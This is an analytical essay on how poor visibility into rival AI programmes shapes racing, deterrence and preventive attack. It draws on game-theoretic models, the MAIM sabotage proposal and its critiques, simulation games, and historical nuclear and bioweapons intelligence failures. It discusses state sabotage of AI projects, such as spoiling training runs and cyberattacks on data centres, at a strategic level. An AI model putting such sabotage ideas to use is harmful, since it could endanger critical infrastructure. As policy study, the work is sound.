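Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and the risk does not fall as that lead grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits rise as its own capability grows and fall as its rival's grows.

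Suppose that both firms start level with safety research. Pacing together is at least as profitable for them as racing together if

effective disaster rate ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

where α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers them. If racing would make both firms' profits grow at a rate of 40 per cent a year and g is 0.5, pacing is better if racing brings a disaster rate of at least 20 per cent a year.

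Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing and find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable when it is intermediate. At intermediate risk, two firms facing the same danger could therefore either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

Hidden progress makes a truce harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can see each other's internal capabilities only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps pace with safety research gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay, where g is the rival's speed as a fraction of full speed. With a delay of six months and g at 0.5, that lead is worth three months of research at full speed. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, so the three to six months that companies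 have often kept major models internal could make a real difference to whether firms can hold to the pace of safety research.

This result is compatible with Armstrong's because the two models make different assumptions. In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what their rivals do, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can speed up if a rival breaks the truce, so knowing each other's position gives both firms a reason to keep the truce. Whether seeing a close rival makes a race safer or more dangerous therefore depends on whether competitors can use the information to hold each other to restraint.

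### A competitor nobody has seen

In all these models, the competitors know how many of them there are. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has only two players because it is about the race between the United States and China, but it acknowledges that private actors and smaller states may be racing too. The conclusions below about a possible hidden laboratory are inferences from Armstrong's model, not published results.

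In the earlier case of two bitter rivals with e = 1, suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the laggard 0.5. The lead is 1, so the leader can choose complete safety. Then suppose the leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a third laboratory exists, which can see the leader's capability and whose own capability could be anywhere between 0 and 2.

At complete safety the leader scores 0.5, so the hidden laboratory could beat it with any capability above 0.5. If the laboratory exists, there is a 75 per cent chance that it is this capable. The leader therefore has a 15 per cent chance of losing to the hidden laboratory, and cannot rely on its lead over the rival it knows.

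However, cutting corners would help the leader very little. Lowering its safety level to 0.9 would reduce its chance of losing only from 15 to 14 per cent, while adding a 10 per cent risk of disaster to every race it won, so it does better to stay completely safe. With these numbers, it has a reason to cut corners only if it thinks the hidden laboratory is more than 80 per cent likely to exist.

More generally, a leader with e = 1 that would otherwise choose complete safety never gains by accepting a risk of disaster greater than q, the probability it assigns to there being a hidden rival. Complete safety is worth at least 1 − q to the leader, because it wins safely whenever there is no hidden rival. A lower safety level s is worth at most s, even if the leader is certain to win.

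A vague suspicion should therefore lead to little corner-cutting, but a firm belief could lead to a lot. If the leader in the example were certain that the laboratory existed, it would lower its safety level to 0.75. If the laboratory did not exist, the leader would be running a 25 per cent risk of disaster without a rival to beat.

Revealing the third laboratory could make this race more dangerous. If it exists and stays hidden from a leader that cuts no corners, the probability of disaster is 25 per cent, averaged over the hidden laboratory's possible capabilities. All of that risk comes from the hidden laboratory cutting just enough corners to win. If the leader could see it too, both would cut corners whenever they were close, and the probability would rise to about 44 per cent. Finding a hidden competitor therefore does not always make a race safer, but this result assumes extreme enmity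 and no luck, so it is not a good reason to keep small laboratories secret.

A hidden lab probably makes it harder for other companies to slow down together. Two companies that can watch each other might be willing to do so, but they can't respond to a third that they can't see, and it may overtake them both if they pause. A company might keep going even if it thinks the chance of that is modest, especially if it expects the winner to stay ahead permanently.

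A small lab is unlikely to overtake the leaders in general ability, so a large developer or state project that hides its progress is a more plausible threat to a truce.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models leave out espionage, which can make a laggard more capable as well as better informed. In Armstrong's model with e = 1, theft that cuts a lead from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the probability of disaster from 20 to 70 per cent. Competitors in these models also can't attack a rival's project, which is often the first option a military planner would consider.

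Most of the models also leave out bargaining. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because both sides benefit from keeping it. But governments have to know roughly who is ahead before they can negotiate one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own result, since secrecy that makes a race safer in the short run can also prevent the trust an agreement needs.

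In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, competitors choose their safety levels only once. In a longer race, the effect of information may change. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that decisiveness can rise as a technology matures, so a disclosure rule that makes competitors more careful at the start could make them reckless near the end. A government that adopted such a rule would need a way to notice the change.

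For AI, the most serious omission from these models is mistaken beliefs. When information is public, competitors in the models know each other's capabilities exactly, but real companies have to rely on leaks, old releases and tests that are too easy for the best AI systems. A leader may therefore think its rival is close even when its lead is large. Suppose a leader with e = 1 has a lead of 1 but believes its lead is only 0.4. It will choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 per cent risk of disaster when it could have won with complete safety.

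## Working out how poor visibility affects deterrence and pre-emptive attack

In most models of an AI race, a competitor that is behind can only work faster, take more risks or give up. A real government could also try to wreck its rival's project. Whether it does will depend on how soon it expects the rival to succeed and how badly it expects to suffer as a result.

### Why a coming shift in power can cause a war

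War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that know each other's strength can usually find a settlement that suits both better than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained in the 1990s why they may still fail to agree when one is about to become much stronger. The rising state can promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing will make it keep that promise.

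Suppose states A and B are in dispute over something worth 10 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each of them 10. If they fight now, A has a 70 per cent chance of winning everything, so war is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 65 and B 35. But next year B will have a new technology that raises its own chance of winning to 90 per cent. War would then be worth 71 to B out of the remaining 90, so B would reject any deal that gave A more than 19. Even if B gave up everything in the first year, A could count on only 29 in total, so A attacks now to get the 60 it expects from war.

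In this example A knows exactly when B will become stronger, but real governments have to estimate the date. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that is developing nuclear weapons and another that sees its progress imperfectly. Without a deal, the observer tolerates the programme until the bomb seems close, and then attacks. Luck affects both when the programme advances and when the observer finds out. As a result, the bomb sometimes comes as a surprise, and the observer sometimes attacks a programme that was not close to success.

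Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* gives the main figures from Bas and Coe's data on 219 cases. When intelligence estimates put a nuclear weapon less than four years away, the chance of a preventive attack was about 6 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent when it seemed further off. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to consider an attack seriously. The estimated time to completion is therefore a better guide to the risk of attack than the existence of a programme. But attacks were rare even when the weapon seemed close, so a few cases could change the percentages a lot. Officials who already want to attack may also produce more alarming estimates.

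Bas and Coe warn that better monitoring can backfire. An observer that sees how little progress a programme has made may become complacent, which gives the programme a chance to succeed.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing this danger in AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival become the only owner of superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, because it would be a threat whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying. They call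 this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already exists.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe actions that a state could take against a rival's AI project. It would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. It might then openly attack data centres or their power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. Finally, it would threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project by building underground, because construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars.

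Under mutual assured destruction, each side only has to notice that it is under attack and have enough weapons left to retaliate. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know what the rival is doing and how close it is to succeeding. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to supply much of this knowledge. At most companies, they write, a spy would need only one undiscovered flaw in Slack, the office messaging service, or in the iPhone. They also hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, so that states could leave ordinary commercial data centres alone.

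"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. It describes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Training runs often give disappointing results without any interference, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But hidden sabotage is less effective as a deterrent, because a government that doesn't realise it was attacked has no reason to back down. Once governments expect such attacks, they may also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate.

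### Whether there is time to act

Breakout time is the time from the first detectable sign of a dangerous project to its success. A rival can stop the project only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

where detection time runs from that first sign until the rival recognises the danger, and response time from then until its sabotage takes effect. The durations below are invented for illustration.

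| Project | Breakout time | Detection time | Response time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data centre for building superintelligence | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| Slow recursion in an existing data centre | 12 months | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Fast recursion in an existing data centre | 1 month | 3 months | 3 months | None: 5 months too late |
| Small laboratory exposed by a former employee shortly before it succeeds | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | None: 2 months too late |

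A government that learned of a rival's new models only when they were released could easily miss its chance to attack pre-emptively, since developers have often kept major models internal for three to six months. It could shorten its response time by planting malicious software in the rival's computers in advance. But a rival that found the software might conclude that an attack was coming and strike first. Cold War bomber crews who were ready to take off on warning created a similar danger.

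Even a successful attack may only delay the rival's project. If the delay is just three months, the attacker soon has to find out what the rival has rebuilt and decide whether to attack again.

### Can governments see enough?

In his AI Frontiers essay, Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why governments may not see enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, as the surprise over DeepSeek showed. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies or inspectors to follow. Intelligence services would have to watch many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States that work on frontier models, and some laboratories have several sites. Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis, because a government that catches a foreign spy in a laboratory can't easily tell whether the spy came to monitor progress or to steal the technology.

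Arnold fears that each side could persuade itself to attack first. A government might expect its rival to attack if the rival believes the government is close to superintelligence, and so decide to strike before that happens. The rival can reason the same way.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think talks about red lines, an agreed ladder of responses and verification would at least make states' behaviour more predictable.

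Hendrycks and Khoja are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the temptation to attack. But a policy of acting on a rival's visible progress still depends on states seeing that progress accurately. They also suggest that a rival which protects its project and refuses transparency, even after mild sabotage, would confirm its belligerent intentions. A government that only wanted to protect its companies' secrets might do the same.

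MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence. The unwanted action must be impossible without crossing a red line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. It must also appear able and willing to act. The penalty must outweigh what the other side would gain, and the other side must care about costs and benefits.

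MIRI sees the red lines as the main weakness, because AI takes over research gradually and there may be no obvious moment when assistance becomes automation. Developers also find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training by building better software around it. A foreign intelligence service, judging from a distance, would find it even harder to tell when a company had crossed the line.

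David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI critique, worries that a recursion could be over before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Years would leave time for sabotage, but two or three months might not, and these projections are forecasts of a process that has never happened. The limited supply of chips for experiments is a reason to expect a slower recursion, at least for AI systems built like today's.

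Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. That is a good defence of vague threats, but everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a company could automate its research without outsiders knowing that it had crossed any line, vague or precise.

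MIRI also objects that the proposal is circular. States are supposed to obtain transparency by threatening sabotage, but without transparency they can't tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with espionage and develop into international verification. This is possible, but states would depend most on spies at the beginning, when they have the fewest ways to detect a false report.

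MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't have to stop superintelligence to be useful, because a rival that has to protect itself has less money left for research.

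MIRI would rather set red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could detect these activities more easily, but such early limits would require the world to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### What changes if the project is small

A small project weakens the case for MAIM more than a large one does. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could sabotage frontier AI because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The small laboratory in the earlier calculation needs about 1,000 chips and less than 2 MW of power. It could rent the chips from a cloud provider or keep them in an ordinary building. Blockading the chip supply would not stop a laboratory that already had enough chips.

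The reply that superintelligence would take months to years is only partly right. A laboratory with 1,000 chips can't run a huge population of AI researchers and their experiments, so its recursive self-improvement should be slower than a large company's. But the extra months don't help a rival that doesn't know the laboratory exists. And there would be no extra months if Steven Byrnes is right that a different kind of AI could become superhuman with little further research or computing power.

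The claim that the race itself causes instability is more convincing, because governments may fear hidden laboratories whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. But they can't sabotage a laboratory they can't find. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help if AI development needed less computing power or became less centralised, but they expect this in "the far future".

A frightened government might instead threaten targets it can find. MIRI considers threatening other AI projects, or even assets unrelated to AI, as a possible way to force a rival to be transparent. A small hidden laboratory could therefore put large, visible ones in danger. Since the small laboratory is unlikely to overtake the leaders, attacking the visible ones would probably be a mistake.

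### When a warning leads to an attack

Better intelligence can make an attack more or less likely, depending on what a government already believes. Suppose a government would lose 100 units if it failed to stop a rival on the verge of superintelligence. An attack always works, but the government loses 20 units by attacking, whether or not the rival was close. If the probability that the rival is close is p, the average loss from waiting is 100p, so the government attacks when p is above 20 per cent.

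It has a warning system that raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases when the rival is close and in 10 per cent when it isn't. After an alarm, the probability that the rival is close is

0.8p ÷ [0.8p + 0.1 × (1 − p)]

A government that puts p at 5 per cent would not attack without the system. In 1,000 such situations, the rival is close in 50, and the system correctly raises an alarm in 40 of them. It also raises 95 false alarms in the other 950. An alarm therefore raises the probability to 40 ÷ 135, or about 30 per cent. The government then attacks, and about 70 per cent of its attacks are mistakes.

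If p is instead 25 per cent, the government would always attack without the system. In 1,000 situations, the system raises 200 correct alarms and 75 false ones. In the other 725 there is no alarm, and the probability that the rival is close falls to about 7 per cent. The same system now prevents an attack in about 72 per cent of cases, but in 50 of those 725 cases the rival is close and nobody stops it.

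| Initial belief that the rival is close | Without the warning system | With the warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | No attack | No attack, even after an alarm |
| 3% to 20% | No attack | Attack after an alarm |
| 20% to 53% | Attack | Attack only after an alarm |
| Above 53% | Attack | Attack even without an alarm |

The system reduces the government's average loss in both examples, from 5 to 3.7 when p is 5 per cent and from 20 to 10.5 when p is 25 per cent. The government will therefore want the system even when it leads to more war, because the government's calculation leaves out the harm to the countries it attacks by mistake.

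For a government that starts out fairly calm, reducing false alarms does more to keep the peace than catching more breakthroughs. Suppose p is 5 per cent and the government attacks only if a second, equally good source also raises an alarm. If the two sources make independent errors, mistaken attacks fall from 95 to between 9 and 10 in every 1,000 situations. However, missed breakthroughs rise from 10 to 18, and waiting for the second source delays detection. The benefit is smaller if both sources rely on the same leak.

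The absence of an alarm is less reassuring when some laboratories may be hidden. If half of all near-breakthroughs would happen where the system can't detect them, its detection rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent. A government that initially put the probability of a near-breakthrough at 30 per cent would then lower its estimate only to 22 per cent if no alarm came, and would attack. With the original system, it would have lowered its estimate to 9 per cent and held back.

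The threshold for attack also depends on how much a government loses by attacking and how likely the attack is to work. If it loses only 2 by covert sabotage, it should use it whenever p is above 2 per cent, so a government that starts at 5 per cent should sabotage even without an alarm. If it loses 20 by attacking and the attack works only half the time, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. The cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would lose the attacker little, so they could make sabotage less violent but much more common. In the exercises that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development without stopping it.

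### Visible projects with uncertain progress

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that a government could hardly keep a superintelligence project secret, because rivals could watch its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would therefore risk war unless rivals failed to understand what superintelligence meant or thought they could still win. Good security would not solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the technology has more reason to attack.

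Katzke and Futerman's argument is convincing for a giant project, but it mostly concerns whether rivals would know the project exists. Rivals could photograph the buildings without learning how close the researchers were to success. That may be worse for stability than full secrecy or full knowledge, because it gives a frightened government a target but no reliable way to tell whether it can safely wait. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that distributed training or more efficient algorithms could make a project harder to distinguish from civilian AI. Telling them apart is already difficult because companies run so many huge data centres for ordinary customers.

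Katzke and Futerman still think restraint is possible, because each state would prefer not to race if it trusted the other to hold back. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0, holding back is better whenever the chance that the other will do the same is above 1 in 9, so monitoring doesn't have to be very good. But if racing alone is worth 9, that chance must be above 1 in 2, and if it is worth more than 10, a state would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

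Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, expects much less visibility. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* he argues that states will remain uncertain about what their rivals can do, what their rivals know about them, and whether better AI would bring victory in a war. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in critical American infrastructure for years. Cooperation looks more attractive if nobody can be confident of winning. Drexler also warns that clear knowledge could be dangerous, because a state that saw it was losing might take extreme measures. He suggests it might set off a nuclear explosion high above the coast, which could destroy electronics in data centres without directly killing people.

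Drexler's case is persuasive when the uncertainty is about whether an advantage in AI would win a war, because a leader who doubts this has less reason to race and less to fear from coming second. Uncertainty about how close a rival is can be more dangerous. In the alarm calculation, it restrains a government that starts at 5 per cent but leads one that starts at 25 per cent to attack.

Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, sees a similar ambiguity. He thinks neither side is likely to know for certain when the other has reached superintelligence. In his view, lasting uncertainty about the nuclear balance could encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying, but it could also make leaders less willing to strike first.

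### Evidence from simulation games

No state is known to have gone to war over superintelligence, so researchers have used games to explore how it might happen. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between 2020 and 2024. Teams representing the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies compete to develop extremely powerful AI, and can keep their research and other actions secret.

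In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Teams often discovered a rival's project by hacking, and they both stole and sabotaged research. The few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly often failed because somebody cheated.

These games are weak evidence of what governments would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many ended in an attack, and the people who ran the games filled in a record for only 17 of the 43. Three of the researchers also helped design the game, ran the sessions and decided the outcomes of many actions. Many of the players came from circles already worried about AI, and none faced the consequences of a real war.

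Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up conventional military strength could be less destabilizing in the games than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because teams had to build up their armed forces in public but could often build up cyber power in secret. Players were also more willing to use cyberattacks because they thought these broke fewer norms, which may explain part of the difference.

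## Checking the reasoning against nuclear and biological weapons programmes

Simulation games can only suggest what frightened governments might do. For past weapons programmes, historians can compare what each side feared with what its rival was really doing. They have paid most attention to cases in which observers were badly wrong, so these cases are poor evidence of how often intelligence services are right, but better evidence of what governments do when they are mistaken.

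### Fission research, 1939 to 1945

According to the essay *Are you really in a race?*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In early 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, he asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb. A group in Paris refused, and American physicists agreed on a system for withholding papers only in 1940. In one example from Bernstein's *Secrets*, the team that discovered plutonium in California in December 1940 sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war.

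This secrecy may have delayed Germany's nuclear programme. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement suggesting that pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist got a discouraging result, probably because his graphite was impure, and the German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Hatz cites Katja Grace's judgement that Szilard's efforts to prevent a nuclear catastrophe had at best limited or ambiguous success.

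The secrecy was also a clue that weapons work was under way. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. When he checked foreign journals for responses, he found none, nor any other new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he concluded that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, warning that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the research, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

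Flerov was right that the United States and Britain had a secret project. Germany had one too, but it was about to stall. He could infer from the missing papers that governments took fission seriously, but not how close any of them was to a bomb.

His inference also depended on physicists having published freely until 1940, which made their silence stand out. A laboratory that has never published gives no such signal, and neither does an AI company that already keeps its best methods secret when it withholds one more paper. A group of academics who suddenly stopped publishing on a promising subject would be easier to notice.

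Partial secrecy can have the same effect. In August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project with deliberate gaps. A later edition left out a sentence about a problem that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from working. The Soviet translators noticed the omission and restored the sentence.

### What the Soviet Union did with the warning

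Flerov's famous letter may not have changed much. The museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. A spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The Soviets also had a copy of the Maud Report, in which British scientists told their government that a bomb was feasible.

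In September 1942 Stalin's government ordered its scientists to resume work on uranium. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, report that the main laboratory had only 100 people in 1944, including support staff. In September 1944 its head, Igor Kurchatov, had just read 3,000 pages of new intelligence about the vast foreign effort. He wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the Soviet position was still "completely unsatisfactory".

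Stalin authorised a crash programme only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. The war with Germany explains much of the delay, but distrust also contributed. Beria feared that the reports from Britain were disinformation, according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. For three years the Soviet government had good information about its rival's progress and did fairly little with it. Much the same happened on a smaller scale with DeepSeek, whose published papers alarmed few officials until the stock market fell.

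### The race against Germany

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German bomb. German scientists had discovered fission, and the German army had leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, working on it as early as September 1939, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Many of the physicists who urged the United States to build a bomb were refugees who knew how able their former colleagues were.

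In June 1942, however, the German leadership decided against a full-scale bomb project. German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the same materials and workers. This was six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago. After Germany had left the race, the Manhattan Project went on to cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year.

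The Allies learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb in late 1944, when Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist who left Los Alamos because there was no longer a German bomb to race against. About eight months later, the United States used atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

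*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the mistaken fear of a German bomb brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That figure is a guess, since nobody knows what the United States would have spent on the bomb in peacetime. But the fear clearly persuaded scientists such as Szilard to push for the project and join it. A correction has to come early to stop a race. By the time this fear proved groundless, the American government had nearly finished the bomb and had another use for it.

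### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many American officials concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles than the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalled in his memoir that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, a danger Albert Wohlstetter had calculated a few years earlier. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

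According to Ellsberg, the Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous, took a long time to fuel and needed a large launch site with a railway, so Khrushchev built very few and waited for a better design.

American intelligence had made a similar mistake about bombers. In the mid-1950s it expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers. The Soviets had only 30 of their new M-4 bombers in 1956, while the American fleet was growing to more than 2,500. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane helped correct that error, but the flights covered only part of the Soviet Union and stopped after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

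That August the United States recovered the first film from a Corona satellite, which had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The official estimates, which the CIA has since declassified, then fell. Analysts put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 ICBM launchers in June 1961, but at 10 to 25 in September, when they expected no marked increase in the following months. They could be fairly confident because they knew what a launch site looked like and that it had to be near a railway, whereas nobody could rule out a hidden AI laboratory in the same way.

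Better information removed the fear but did not stop the build-up. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that the arsenal was larger than the country needed because it had been built without knowing how many missiles the Soviets would later build. Satellites could not have shown that, since they reveal only existing missiles. Still, Air Force commanders had wanted several thousand, so the new estimates may have helped to keep the number down. President Johnson was more enthusiastic about satellites, saying in 1967 that before they arrived, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

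The correction also had a downside. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave a speech letting the Soviets know that the Americans had seen through their bluff. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev, who had dropped an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and treats the Soviet test of the largest bomb in history on 30 October as a response. But Khrushchev had announced that test before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech can't have caused it.

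The essay's other suggestion, that the speech contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, is more plausible. Khrushchev now knew that the Americans knew how weak he was, which must have made the later news of their first-strike plan more alarming. Putting missiles in Cuba was a quick way to make up for the ones he had not built. The satellites had reassured the Americans, who were stronger, but had also exposed the bluff that protected the Soviets.

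### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest historical match to AI research that leaves a small physical trace. A missile needs a launch site, but a biological weapons institute can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of biological weapons but included no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built what *Are you really in a race?* describes as the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that Biopreparat had employed about 30,000 people at its peak.

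Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but had little idea of its scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Two years later the United States accused the Soviets of supplying toxin weapons to their allies in Southeast Asia, where witnesses had described a "yellow rain". Independent scientists found that samples were largely bee droppings. The American government was right that the Soviets were breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but the evidence it publicised made the charge easier to dismiss.

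Western governments learned the truth from people who had worked at Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the organisation. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. By then Western governments had missed most of the programme for about 15 years.

The Soviet side was mistaken too. According to *Are you really in a race?*, it believed the United States was ahead in genetics and would cheat on the convention, although President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and his government had destroyed the stockpile. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence reinforced the mistake by feeding the Soviets false reports of a secret American programme. In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work.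 He later wrote that this convinced him there was no American programme.

It is hard to tell how much this belief mattered. Soviet generals may have wanted the weapons anyway, and a cheating government has reason to claim that its rival cheated too. But if the belief was sincere, a real and public act of restraint failed to reassure the other side because nobody could check it.

The Soviets overestimated the American biological weapons programme and used that to justify their own. The Americans underestimated the Soviet programme, so they stayed out of a race but were also less prepared for an attack. Ignorance of a hidden project can therefore keep a rival from reacting for years while the danger grows.

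Defectors are not always reliable. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to help justify its 2003 invasion, and he later admitted that he had made it up. A single former employee may be the only source on a small AI laboratory, so governments would also risk ignoring a true report or attacking because of a false one.

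### Spies and the spread of the bomb

Spying with U-2 aircraft and Corona satellites made American leaders less afraid. Spying on the Manhattan Project had a very different result, because the spies stole information about how to build the bomb as well as news of the project's progress.

Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test. Having two sources mattered because the people in charge of the Soviet programme feared a trick and expected Stalin to have them shot if the test failed. The spies also weakened a Western attempt to control materials. The Allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, but the poorer Soviet ore was good enough to make plutonium.

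Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme vary. Kovalchuk and colleagues put it at about a year, but they work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, so they have a reason to give its scientists much of the credit. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spies. Using the stolen plans still took work, because Soviet scientists had to check everything themselves.

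American intelligence had very little information about the Soviet bomb. On 20 September 1949, the CIA still thought the most probable date for a first Soviet test was mid-1953, although the Soviets had tested a bomb three weeks earlier. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the United States detected the test only because officials had hurried to set up a long-range monitoring system.

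The surprise led the Americans to make the opposite mistake and overestimate Soviet progress. Supporters of a hydrogen bomb argued that a country which had built an atomic bomb so early might already be ahead on the next weapon, and in January 1950 President Truman decided to pursue one. In fact, Soviet scientists spent years on an unworkable design, based on early American ideas that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on, and gave it up only in early 1954. They had more success with their own design, which they tested in August 1953. Until that test, the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme and assumed that it was going as fast as possible.

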